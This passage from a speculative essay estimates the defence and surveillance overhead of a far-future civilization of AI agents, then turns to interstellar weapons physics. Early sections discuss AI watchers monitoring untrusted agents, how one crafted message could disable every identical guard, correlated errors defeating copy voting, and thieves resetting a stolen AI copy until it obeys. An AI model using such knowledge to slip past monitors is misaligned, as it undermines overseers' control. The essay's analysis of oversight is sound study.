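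The argument works for watching humans because it assumes that AI systems will far outnumber them. With a trillion AI systems and 8.2 billion humans, assigning one AI system to watch each human would occupy 0.8 percent of the AI systems. In a civilization of AI agents, most of the agents that need watching might themselves be AI. If the institution trusts none of its workers and assigns each one a watcher that uses as many resources as the worker, half of all its agents are watchers, assuming the watchers need no watching. If a tenth of all agents are untrusted, the watchers take up another tenth.

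Finnveden and colleagues point out that a watcher may not understand what a much more capable agent is doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own. They also suggest that it could concentrate on access to powerful weapons, unauthorised departures into space and perhaps the spread of certain ideas, rather than watch everything. The share spent on surveillance could therefore be anywhere from a tiny fraction to a half, depending mainly on how many agents the institution can trust without watching them.

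### Backups

Unlike a human organization, a civilization of software agents can keep spare copies of members it might lose. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculate how many copies an agent would need for a chance of surviving forever. If each copy has probability μ of disappearing in a given period, independently of the others, the probability that all N disappear in the same period is μᴺ.

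Suppose μ is 0.01 and a period is one year. A single copy has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. If the agent keeps three copies and replaces any loss within the year, the chance of losing all three in one year is one in a million. But over a million years, the agent's chance of survival is again 37 percent. Over a long enough time, any fixed number of copies will fail.

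The number of copies therefore has to grow, but it can grow very slowly. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that logₐ(t) copies at time t, rounded to a whole number, are enough if 1 < a < 1/μ. The risks in all future periods then add up to a finite total. With μ at 0.01, a must be below 100, so the agent has to add copies somewhat faster than one for every hundredfold increase in its age.

For example, the agent could keep two copies in years 1 to 9, three in years 10 to 99, four in years 100 to 999, and so on. The risk of losing every copy is about 9 × 0.01², or 0.09 percent, in the first nine years and 90 × 0.01³, or 0.009 percent, in the next ninety. The risk falls tenfold with each stage, so the total over all time is 0.1 percent. After a billion years the agent would have only eleven copies and need to replace one about every nine years.

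Backups would add almost nothing to overhead. They might also reduce the need for arms, because a threat to destroy one copy matters much less to an agent that has others. Rivals that interact repeatedly can stay disarmed only if the victim of an attack can survive and rearm, and backups with hidden hardware make that more likely. But an agent with a hundred hidden copies can still lose its factories and power stations, so backups alone may reduce the exposed fraction, θ, very little.

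### Flaws that every copy shares

The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently. If an event that destroys every copy has a one in a million chance of happening each year, an agent has an even chance of disappearing within about 700,000 years, whether it has 11 copies or 11 billion. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice. Some arise in the backup system itself, which might fail to detect that a copy is missing. An agent can reduce these risks by running several independent backup systems. Partial dependence is less harmful. If half of the copies always fail together and the rest fail independently, 20 copies are as safe as 11 fully independent ones.

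Guards that run identical software share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a message that disables one can disable every copy, whereas a bribe that works on one human sentry may not work on the next. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choices even when they have a huge number of options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of a software project. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and are not all built on the same model.

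Shared flaws also weaken another safeguard that Finnveden and colleagues propose, which is to have many copies vote so that random changes in their goals cancel out. If eleven copies each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 0.03 percent of the time. But if all the copies are wrong together in 1 percent of situations, adding more copies cannot reduce the error rate below 1 percent.

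*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a simple formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two voters. When ρ is 0.3, eight attempts by an AI model count as 2.6 independent attempts. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that, by this measure, a committee is never worth more than 1/ρ independent voters. When ρ is 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters.

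Using different AI models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models with the same developer or basic architecture, and among more accurate models. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that asking copies of one model to use different strategies did not work in competition mathematics. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to set better voting rules. The best threshold depended on how harmful it was to accept something false compared with rejecting something true. A civilization that feared disloyalty more than wasted work could, for example, reset an agent whenever two of eleven testers objected. This would catch more disloyal agents but also raise more false alarms, and it would still miss a flaw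 that none of the testers could see.

The civilization could also build guards to several independent designs, so that one flaw would disable only some of them. It would then lose some of the supervision savings that come from copying identical guards, because it would have to test each design separately, and the designs might differ in their goals as well as their weaknesses. The extra testing would be small per guard if it were spread over trillions of copies. It would be harder to show that the designs are independent, since the same engineers, or AI systems trained on the same data, may repeat a mistake in all of them.

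### Stolen copies

Someone who steals a copy of an AI engineer can run it on as many computers as they own, while kidnapping a human engineer gains them only one unwilling worker. Shulman expects the incentive for piracy to be greater than for any present-day software, because emulations would do the work that now accounts for most of a business's costs. A loyal copy might refuse to work for the thief or sabotage its tasks, but the thief could use the same methods as the owner, testing the copy, altering it and resetting it after every failure until they had a version that obeyed.

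Copying an agent gives thieves more chances to steal it, as well as a greater reward. If a thief has a one in a million chance per year of stealing an agent from any one computer, and the agent runs on a million computers, the thief has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once within a year. Backups prevent an agent from being lost unless every copy is lost, but they also add to the risk of theft, because a rival needs only one copy to learn the agent's secrets. Encryption can protect a dormant backup if the owner keeps the key elsewhere, but a computer has to be able to read an agent to run it.

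Shared goals would at least reduce theft by insiders, since loyal copies would have no reason to sell secrets. Hanson points out that a group of copies would still need protection from other groups, which might steal its members and enslave them. In the contest model, such theft raises θ. The owner keeps the original, so it loses less than if a rival had seized a factory. But it may lose its advantage over that rival and have to replace every code and plan the stolen copy knew.

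### Armies that grow as fast as hardware

A civilization can train one soldier and load it into every suitable machine it has. The size of its army then depends on its hardware, some of which may already be doing civilian work. If cargo robots are useful in combat, a million of them could become a million soldiers in the time it takes to load a program.

If copying lets every rival field ten times as many soldiers for the same resources, this alone does not change the share each spends on defence. Each army becomes ten times as large, but the contest formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides' arms, which stays the same.

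A civilization that can convert its cargo robots into soldiers within a day could still keep a smaller army in peacetime. But its neighbours know that it could also attack within a day, and an inspector who counts only soldiers would find almost none. The risk is small if both sides can see a conversion begin and respond equally fast. If one side could win before the other finished converting its robots, both would want forces that were always ready.

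Copying may also make an army more willing to accept losses. Shulman imagines two powers, one of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care mainly about themselves. Either could destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. This would be a disaster for the individuals, since each would face a 90 percent chance of death. The superorganisms could treat it as a temporary loss of hardware and restore their members from saved copies, partly with equipment taken from the loser.

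How long the loss lasts depends on how quickly they can rebuild. Recovering from a 90 percent loss takes a little over three doublings. Shulman mentions economies of emulations that might double every few weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, the recovery would take about three months, and the threat of retaliation would be weak. A civilization that already used most of the energy in its galaxy could not grow like that. It could restore its soldiers from backups, but it would have to rebuild the machines that collected its energy, and it might never recover matter that the war had flung into deep space. A rival would have to threaten its energy and matter to deter it, because killing its soldiers would do it little harm.

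## Attack and defence across light-years

How much a civilization must devote to protecting its energy and matter depends on how hard it is to attack something light-years away. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a civilization that controls the Andromeda galaxy attacking one that controls the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Both have mature technology and roughly equal resources.

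Millidge, an AI researcher who admits to not being a physicist, concludes that the attacker would have to use far more energy and matter than the defender. A surprise attack could cripple a careless civilization, but it is very unlikely to wipe out a prepared one. Wiblin's talk retells this analysis, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Nobody can test the conclusion, but much of it rests on known physics, and the arithmetic is easy to check.

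### Beams

A galaxy-scale civilization would probably surround many of its stars with swarms of solar collectors, called Dyson spheres. These could also power lasers, and almost nothing between galaxies would absorb the light. Millidge estimates that an attacker could concentrate 10³⁵ watts, roughly 1 percent of the light of a large galaxy, on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about a millisecond. Millidge gives 10 microseconds and Wiblin "a few microseconds", both too short, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

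The size of the laser needs a bigger correction. Every beam spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is about

1.22 × λ × L / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, L the distance and D the width of the laser or array of lasers. For green light from Andromeda to make a spot 300 kilometres in radius, D has to be about 48 million kilometres, or a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge suggests a width of thousands of kilometres, which is about 10,000 times too small. An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out the error but gives a width of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which would be right for microwaves and is thousands of times too large for visible light.

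Fixed targets would be vulnerable either way. An array 5,000 kilometres wide would make a spot nearly 3 million kilometres in radius. The Earth would intercept only a tiny part of the beam, but that would be enough to destroy the planet within minutes. A mature civilization could probably also build the larger array, since Millidge expects it to have telescope arrays 300 times wider.

Beams give no warning because no signal can reach the target before the beam does. They are hard to aim because light delay means the beam arrives 5 million years after the moment shown in the attacker's picture of the target. Stars follow predictable orbits over that time, but a habitat, meaning an inhabited structure with engines, can change course. An unforeseen drift of 1 metre per second, slower than walking, would move it about 1,000 Earth–Sun distances. Covering a disc of that radius with 300-kilometre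 beam spots would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ shots. At a thousand shots a second, the highest rate Millidge mentions, that would take about 9 million years for one habitat.

The attacker could instead widen the beam to cover the whole disc. Millidge expects this to reduce the beam's effect to "moderate warming", but if the habitat drifts at 1 metre per second, 10³⁵ watts spread over the disc would still be nearly 1,000 times as intense as sunlight on Earth. At 100 metres per second, the beam would have to cover 10,000 times the area and would be a tenth as intense as sunlight. That speed is still modest, since the Earth orbits the Sun about 300 times as fast.

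Another objection in the critique is that lasers all over a galaxy cannot coordinate during a battle, because signals between them take up to 100,000 years. But only lasers within the same array need to stay in step. Separate arrays can be given a shared target long in advance, and 100,000 years adds little to a delay of 5 million. The critique has a better objection to Millidge's idea of hiding important equipment behind a black hole. A black hole's gravity bends passing light inwards, so some of the beam would converge behind it.

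### Projectiles

The second weapon is a relativistic kill vehicle, a lump of matter that travels at close to the speed of light and needs no explosive. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that 1,000 kilograms carry the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT at half the speed of light, and 131 billion tons at 99 percent. The world's nuclear weapons total about 6.5 billion tons. The attacker has to supply at least as much energy at launch as the projectile carries, and loses the matter for good.

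A projectile, unlike a beam, can search for its target on the way. Millidge imagines it surveying the defender's galaxy during the last ten thousand to hundred thousand years of flight, choosing a habitat and steering towards it until impact.

But the projectile also travels more slowly than light, so the defender may see it coming. If the launch happens d light-years away, its light arrives after d years and the projectile after d/v years, where v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The warning time is the difference, d(1/v − 1) years. If the defender misses the launch, d is instead the distance at which it first notices the projectile.

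| Where the defender first sees the projectile | Warning at 0.9 of light speed | At 0.99 | At 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away | 278,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |
| A sensor 100,000 light-years out | 11,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| A neighbouring star, 4 light-years away | 5 months | 15 days | 35 hours |
| 100 Earth–Sun distances away | 1.5 hours | 8 minutes | 50 seconds |

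Near the speed of light, an attacker can shorten the defender's warning by a much larger factor than the extra energy required. Going from 0.9 to 0.999 of the speed of light takes about 16 times as much energy but cuts the warning to less than a hundredth of what it was.

The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it, because space is so empty that a projectile pushed off course will almost certainly never hit anything. Lasers can blind its sensors and boil material off one side, which pushes it the other way. The defender has to push it further off course than its engines can correct, but the projectile carries limited fuel, while the lasers can draw power from a star.

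According to the critique, this takes more energy than Millidge implies. In its example, a projectile of a billion kilograms is one light-hour from a target 100 kilometres across. Deflecting it takes about 10²⁰ joules, while launching it at 0.9 of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶, a million times as much. The example allows the defender about 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cover the distance. That is too long, because only 400 seconds are left when light from the projectile reaches the defender, and the defender's laser beam takes almost half of that to reach the projectile. The push therefore has to be about 19 times as strong, but the defender still uses only about one sixty-thousandth of the attacker's energy.

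### Invasion ships

Beams and projectiles can only destroy. An attacker that wants the other galaxy's resources has to send machines that stop there and build, and stopping takes a lot of fuel. A ship travelling at 0.9 of the speed of light would need 3.4 tonnes of fuel for each tonne it brought to rest, even with a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into light. With exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, it would need about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel per tonne. The attacker would also have to accelerate all that fuel first.

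A ship can save the fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between the stars. Either way, the defender could easily see it coming, because a braking rocket points its exhaust at the defender and a magnetic sail glows. Millidge expects a large fleet to take thousands of years to stop, so the defender would have at least that long to prepare. The ships would also be more fragile than projectiles. They would arrive millions of light-years from their own factories, while the defender would have factories nearby and would have long since claimed the accessible resources.

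Millidge therefore expects ships to matter only late in a war. The attacker would first fire beams and waves of projectiles at fixed targets, timed to arrive together. Projectiles travelling at 0.9 of the speed of light would have to be launched 278,000 years before the beams. The attacker would keep firing for millions of years without knowing what it had hit, since the first results would take 5 million years to reach it. Once there were gaps in the defences, small self-replicating probes would enter the defender's galaxy, use the wreckage for resources, and build beam weapons there, where the delay in aiming is only hundreds or thousands of years.

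### Why short distances help the attacker

If the rivals live around neighbouring stars, most of the defender's advantage disappears. At 4 light-years the delay in aiming is 8 years, during which a drift of 1 metre per second moves a habitat about 250,000 kilometres, less than the distance to the Moon. The attacker could cover that area with about 700,000 shots, which would take twelve minutes at a thousand shots a second. A laser array 77 kilometres wide could make the same 300-kilometre spot.

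The habitat would have to drift at about 625 kilometres per second to be as hard to find as it was from Andromeda. At that speed it would leave its star behind unless it kept turning, and large, unpredictable turns use a lot of fuel.

Distance also determines how much of a defence has to exist before an attack. A civilization that sees projectiles leave Andromeda at 0.9 of the speed of light has 278,000 years to build the lasers it needs, so in peacetime it could make do with good sensors and a few lasers. If the projectiles leave a neighbouring star at 0.99 of the speed of light, it has 15 days, so its lasers must already be in place. There is no time to prepare for a beam from any distance, because it arrives as soon as it can be seen.

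Millidge thinks defence has a small advantage between neighbouring stars, but a much smaller one than between galaxies. Two galaxies that each act as one agent might therefore need fewer arms than one galaxy divided among many independent star systems. In the contest model, a divided galaxy contains more rivals, and they are close enough for a lead in arms to matter.

### Stealth, numbers and speed

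All the warning times assume that the defender can see the projectile. An attacker would keep its projectiles cold and dark, and Millidge admits that defenders are not certain to detect them. But sunlight and collisions with gas would warm a fast projectile, making it easier to detect. Hoang and Loeb (2020), in *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects*, calculated this heating and found that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect an object about 400 metres across at 100 Earth–Sun distances if it moved at a tenth of the speed of light or more.

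That would be little use against a weapon. Their estimate assumes an exposure of 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, but a projectile travelling at 0.9 of the speed of light would arrive 1.5 hours after its light. Korhonen roughly estimates that a telescope like Hubble would give 12 to 24 hours of warning of a slower probe, travelling at 0.12 of the speed of light. Defenders would need much larger telescopes and, above all, sensors much further out. Millidge proposes placing sensors up to millions of light-years from the galaxy and scattering dust along the likely approaches, so that projectiles would light up as they hit it.

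An attacker might also launch more projectiles than the defender can deal with. Deflecting each one takes far less energy than launching it, but both sides have energy to spare. Millidge thinks a galaxy could launch trillions or quintillions. A quintillion (10¹⁸) projectiles of 1,000 kilograms each would have about the same mass as the dwarf planet Ceres. With perfectly efficient launchers, a 10³⁵-watt power supply would take about 20 minutes to provide the energy to launch them all at 0.9 of the speed of light.

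Suppose the defender has 100 billion laser stations and each can deflect a thousand projectiles a second. If the swarm is spread evenly over the galaxy, the stations can deflect all of it in under three hours. If the attacker sends the whole swarm into a region with a million stations, those stations would need more than thirty years, but the swarm might arrive within a day.

Millidge does not calculate how large a swarm would be needed to clear a region, so the claim that war would use more resources than it gained is less well supported than the claim that deflection takes few resources. The defender's best protection against a swarm may be to have no target worth concentrating it on. Survivors elsewhere in the galaxy could also retaliate, and they would be much closer to the cleared region than any settlers the attacker sent.

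Large differences in wealth make this problem worse. According to the critique, Millidge's assumption of equal sides almost guarantees the result, and rivals could well be unequal. Korhonen notes that the median Earth-like planet in our galaxy is probably 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. If technology has a ceiling, an older civilization will eventually lose its lead in knowledge, but it can still own a hundred times as many galaxies as its neighbour.

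Extreme speed also threatens the defence, because a fast enough weapon arrives almost as soon as the light that reveals it. Physicists describe such speeds by the factor γ, which is how many times more slowly time passes aboard than outside. At 90% of the speed of light, γ is 2.3. At a γ of 10,000, a projectile from Andromeda would arrive less than five days after the light from its launch.

But it would then have trouble aiming. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) calculates that, from a vessel approaching the Earth at that speed, the roughly 10,000 years of human civilization would appear to pass in less than a year. The paper treats this as a danger to travellers, who would have little time to react to new threats, but a weapon chasing a moving habitat would have the same problem. It would also be harder to steer. A sideways burn that changes the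 projectile's speed by 1 metre per second in its own frame moves it sideways at only a tenth of a millimetre per second in the defender's frame. The defender's push loses effect in much the same way, but a habitat that moves unpredictably no longer needs to push. A faster projectile is therefore more like a beam, in that it gives less warning but is harder to aim.

A projectile also has to survive the journey. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, find that radiation left over from the Big Bang causes serious drag only at a γ of around 100 million, and that there is little debris between galaxies but much more inside them. At a γ of 10,000, a dust grain weighing a hundred-trillionth of a gram would hit with the energy of about 2 grams of TNT, and a projectile crossing thousands of light-years of a galaxy's disc would meet enormous numbers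 of such grains. They also think the radiation scattered off a very fast object could reveal it from far away, although that signal would arrive only just before the object.

### Weapons nobody has invented

Millidge assumes no surprises in physics, but *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that at the limits of technology, destruction will eventually defeat any defence. Its main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and a bubble of destruction expands at the speed of light. Neither distance nor lasers would protect against it. The essay's 50 percent estimate of the chance that vacuum decay is possible is a guess.

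*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* then argues that small risks add up. For example, if each of 100 million independent star systems had a one in a trillion chance per year of setting off such a disaster, the chance of at least one within 10,000 years would be 63 percent. One reply is that most of the disasters on the paper's list either allow some defence or depend on shaky physics. For instance, a civilization that monitors its own galaxy could destroy self-replicating killer probes while they were few.

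Vacuum decay would be a poor weapon for conquest because it leaves nothing to conquer and eventually reaches whoever started it, so only an attacker that does not mind losses would use it. If it is possible, more arms would not protect a civilization from it. The civilization would have to stop anyone from triggering it, and might spend heavily on surveillance to do so.

### Young civilizations and first strikes

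The defences that Millidge describes take a mature civilization a long time to build. Until then it lives on planets and around stars, whose positions an enemy can predict millions of years ahead. Humanity is exposed in this way now, and would still be after building its first Dyson sphere. Millidge is somewhat reassured that life on Earth has been visible to large telescopes for hundreds of millions of years and nobody has destroyed it. For the same reason, Wiblin considers an attack in the next thousand years very unlikely.

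A civilization that could become dangerous later is easiest to destroy while it is young. According to the Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, a civilization that detects another should therefore strike it at once. If the argument were right, civilizations would have to spend heavily on hiding and on striking first, however strong their defences would be once they matured.

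Korhonen replies by appealing to nuclear deterrence. Destroying a harmless neighbour adds little security, while a dangerous one may have ships or outposts that survive and strike back. Other civilizations may also be watching. Because flights between stars take decades or centuries, the defender need not keep its forces on constant alert, so deterrence could cost less than it did in the Cold War. It is weakest for a civilization confined to one or a few worlds, which is easy to destroy and likely to feel threatened.

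Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines what happens when a civilization cannot know who else is out there. Of sixteen earlier treatments of the problem, ten assumed a fixed list of players. In one of Dam's examples, a civilization knows that its neighbour will keep attacking it. If nobody else acts, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 out of three periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an undetected third civilization might punish the striker, or deal with the aggressor and help the victim. Dam proves that striking is the better choice regardless of the civilization's other beliefs only if it puts the chance that any such outsider will act at 44.5 percent or less. With 200 later periods instead of two, the limit falls to 3.9 percent.

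Dam's result undermines the claim that striking first is always the safe choice, but it doesn't show that peace is safer, because it applies equally to doing nothing and to cooperating. An unseen outsider might punish those too. How much a young civilization should fear its neighbours depends on what it believes about civilizations it has never seen.

### What a strong defence saves

Defence dominance makes war unprofitable only if someone pays for the defence. Suppose that taking a piece of property costs k times what its owner has spent on guarding it. The owner must then spend at least 1/k of the property's value to make an attack unprofitable.

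| Cost of taking compared with guarding (k) | Share the owner has to spend |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The owner could devote as little as 2.5 percent of its resources to defence, the share that humans spend on armed forces, only if defence took one-fortieth of the resources that attack does (k = 40). The energy needed to deflect a single projectile suggests a k in the tens of thousands between galaxies. But that estimate leaves out the sensors, the difficulty of stopping a swarm, and the resources needed to keep a civilization dispersed and moving, which would not be counted as military spending. Between neighbouring stars, where the defender's advantage is small, k might not be far above 1.

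The owner also can't stop maintaining its defences just because nobody is attacking. An attacker in Andromeda bases its decision on an outdated picture and on what it expects to find when it arrives. A civilization that let its defences decay might believe it was safe for millions of years before an attack arrived.

Wiblin infers from Millidge's analysis that probably few of the universe's resources will go to waste. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading the next one. Wiblin expects a settlement phase of a few million years to decide almost entirely who owns what, leaving little reason to fight afterwards. This is plausible for rivals in separate galaxies that want resources and mind losing them. It is a weaker guide to the resources spent on attack and defence inside a galaxy, and it gives little indication of how much output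 dispersal would use up.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers how long the first division of space could last. In human history, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way to overcome them. A civilization with mature technology would have no such inventions left to make. If star systems were then much easier to hold than to take, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, whether they had arrived first, bought them at auction, or been assigned them under an agreed rule. Owners might still trade stars or give them away, but the first allocation would strongly influence every later one.

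MacAskill's argument depends on defence being strong between star systems, but Millidge finds that defence is weakest there. A lasting division of galaxies among different owners is therefore more plausible than a lasting division of the stars within one galaxy, unless agreements also bind the stars' owners.

Permanent ownership would also make the first claim extraordinarily valuable, and rivals might spend nearly everything they had on arriving first or driving others off. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. With so little energy needed, many groups could join the race, and they could use the same launchers to fire projectiles at each other's ships. The waste would still be tiny compared with a galaxy's later output. If rivals used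 the entire output of a thousand stars for a million years, the total would equal about four days' output from a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

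## Defence costs outside any military budget

Lasers and sensors might take only a thousandth of a galaxy-scale civilization's output, but they protect it well only if it has made itself hard to hit. Anything it gives up to do this also counts as defence overhead.

Millidge describes a prepared civilization as one that keeps nothing vital at predictable sites such as stars or the black hole at the centre of its galaxy. Its large structures change course every few thousand years. It avoids dense computing centres because they would be tempting targets. Distant telescopes can detect the heat from working factories, so the civilization also keeps spare factories switched off on obscure orbits, perhaps for millions of years.

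The civilization must make these changes before a threat appears, because beams arrive without warning and spreading out is slow. It would move a star's hydrogen into mobile habitats by star lifting, which means heating the star's surface until gas escapes. Even if all the Sun's light went into this work without losses, removing all the gas would take at least 30 million years. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) simulates a gentler version, meant to keep the Earth habitable for longer. At that rate, removing the whole Sun would take 40 billion years.

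The spare factories may be the smallest of these losses, and giving up black holes could be a far larger one. If building a factory takes 1 percent of what it produces over its working life, keeping one idle spare for every working factory uses about 1 percent of output, plus upkeep.

### Black holes as power stations

Matter falling towards a black hole usually forms a disc. Friction heats the disc, which radiates energy before the matter falls in. The faster the hole spins, the closer matter can orbit and the more energy it releases. *Astrophysical Black Holes* (2019) puts the energy released at 5.7 percent of the matter's mass for a hole that does not spin and 42 percent at the maximum spin. No real hole can reach the maximum, and 20 to 30 percent is more realistic for fast-spinning ones. *Extracting Energy from Accretion into Kerr Black Hole* proposes alternating between adding matter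 to a hole and drawing energy from its spin, which could raise the yield to about 43 percent.

| Use of the fuel | Share of its mass released as energy | Compared with fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a Sun-like star shine for its main lifetime | 0.07% | 0.1 times |
| Fusing all the hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 1 |
| Feeding it to a black hole that does not spin | 5.7% | 8 times |
| Feeding it to a fast-spinning black hole | 30% | 43 times |
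| The same at the theoretical maximum | 42% | 60 times |

A civilization that could convert 42 percent of its fuel's mass to energy but settles for fusion loses 98.3 percent of its usable energy. If it could have converted only 30 percent, it still loses 97.7 percent. Either loss is proportionally far larger than any peacetime military budget on Earth, and it would occur even if the civilization had no weapons.

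Almost all of this loss comes from no longer feeding matter to black holes. Millidge's example of a vulnerable site is a plant that draws energy from the spin of the central black hole, and abandoning it would matter much less. Pinochet (2025), in *Rotating black holes*, calculates that spin can account for at most 29 percent of a black hole's mass. The Milky Way's central black hole has a mass of about 4.3 million Suns, so its spin holds at most the energy equivalent of 1.25 million solar masses. Fusing 100 billion solar masses of hydrogen would release the energy equivalent of 700 million solar masses.

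The civilization may also not have to abandon black holes completely. Millidge suggests treating a fixed power station as expendable and beaming its energy to computers that keep moving. If an attack destroys the station after it has used a third of the fuel at a 30 percent yield, and the civilization fuses the rest, the average yield is still 10.5 percent, or 15 times the yield from fusion alone. The remaining fuel has to be stored away from the station to survive the attack.

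Smaller black holes could replace the central one. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) finds that a black hole with the mass of a star gives off several hundred times the Sun's power even at a thousandth of its maximum steady output. Black holes contain about 3 percent as much mass as stars do, based on figures in Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. A galaxy with 100 billion solar masses of stars could therefore contain 300 million black holes of ten solar masses each. At a thousandth of their maximum steady output, they would together produce about as much power as all the galaxy's stars.

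A civilization could also move its black holes. If mirrors held by a hole's gravity sent all its light in one direction, the recoil would change the hole's speed by 1 metre per second in about 1,500 years. The civilization could use the light for work first, because the waste heat would push just as hard. After 5 million years, the hole could be nearly 30 light-years from where an attacker in Andromeda expected it. A projectile could still home in on such a bright site, so the site would need defensive lasers. But the civilization would not have to give up most of its energy.

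### Taking stars apart

Over a star's lifetime, mobile habitats that run on fusion could get more energy from the same hydrogen than Dyson spheres could. Wiblin describes the habitats as "somewhat less energy efficient", which may be true of the equipment. But a Sun-like star fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen during its main lifetime, because the gas in its outer layers never reaches the core. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it radiates 0.068 percent of its mass. Fusing all its hydrogen would release about 0.5 percent, since about a quarter of the star was helium to begin with. Dispersed habitats could therefore get about seven times as much energy, and lifting the gas out of the star would take less than a thousandth of the energy they gained.

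The gain is much smaller for red dwarfs, the smallest stars, because they mix their gas and eventually burn nearly all their hydrogen. The gain also depends on a reactor that nobody knows how to build. Fusion experiments on Earth use rare, heavy forms of hydrogen, but stars destroy almost all of theirs early in life, and ordinary hydrogen fuses extremely slowly even at the centre of the Sun. If a small reactor could never burn ordinary hydrogen, a civilization that took its stars apart would lose its main source of power unless it fed the gas to black holes.

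### Moving and thinking

Staying unpredictable also uses fuel. If a habitat changed its speed by 1 metre per second every 5,000 years, using a rocket with an exhaust speed of 10,000 kilometres per second, it would expel about 2 percent of its mass over a billion years. If each change were 100 metres per second, it would expel 86 percent.

The habitat could reduce this by radiating its waste heat in one direction. By the time it had fused all its hydrogen, the push from the heat could have produced speed changes totalling about 2,100 kilometres per second. That would cover the smaller manoeuvres for 10 billion years but the larger ones for only 100 million. Small manoeuvres are enough against an enemy in another galaxy, but a civilization with enemies around neighbouring stars needs larger ones and will use up its fuel much sooner.

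Spreading out also limits how fast a single mind can think, since its parts have to exchange signals. Light crosses a computer the size of the Moon in about a hundredth of a second. If a civilization spread a billion billion habitats evenly over the disc of the Milky Way, each would be about a light-week from its nearest neighbours, and a reply would take two weeks. A job that needed twelve days of computing would take 26 days if it needed one reply, and nearly 40 years if it needed a thousand replies, one after another.

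How much this matters depends on what the civilization wants. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization can pursue a goal such as creating many happy lives separately in each place, but cannot run a computation that way if it has to update its overall state before every step. Each habitat could also hold a very capable mind. Dividing 100 billion solar masses among a billion billion habitats would give each nearly three times the mass of the Moon, though most of that would be fuel. The civilization would therefore mainly lose minds larger than a single habitat, and results that are worth much less if they come late.

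### A share of income and a share of the stock

Slow thinking would matter less to a patient civilization, and waiting may let it do more computing with the same energy. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a given amount of energy could eventually support up to 10³⁰ times as much computing as it can now. They suggest that civilizations might store their fuel and lie dormant for more than a trillion years. Other researchers have questioned whether waiting brings this gain.

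A sleeping civilization still has to guard itself. If it uses 10²⁷ watts to maintain itself and 10²⁸ watts, about the output of 26 Suns, for sensors and lasers, defence takes 91 percent of the energy it uses each year. That share makes it look extremely militarised, even though it has used very little of its fuel.

For a civilization living off a finite stock, the better measure is the share of the whole stock that guarding will use:

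share = guard power × time / total energy in the fuel

If the civilization has 100 billion solar masses of hydrogen and fusion converts 0.7 percent of that mass to energy, the total is about 1.25 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The table shows what share of this energy a guard force of 10²⁸ watts would use, and how much smaller that share would be if black holes released 42 percent of the fuel's mass as energy.

| Years of guarding | Share of the fuel, if fused | Share of the fuel, if fed to black holes |
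|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2.5 billionths | 0.04 billionths |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.5% | 0.04% |
| 10²⁰ | 25% | 0.4% |

In the fusion case, guarding takes 10¹⁹ years to use 2.5 percent of the fuel, which matches the human defence share. By then, according to Sandberg and colleagues, chance encounters would have thrown a large fraction of the stars out of an untended galaxy. A guard force using one four-billionth of the power of the Milky Way's starlight today could eventually consume even a quarter of the fuel.

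Guards use energy for as long as they are needed, so a civilization that saves its fuel for later spends more energy on guarding than one that uses its fuel quickly. Sleeping until temperatures fall reduces the energy needed for computing, but does little to reduce the energy needed to deflect a projectile.

### How long the guards are needed

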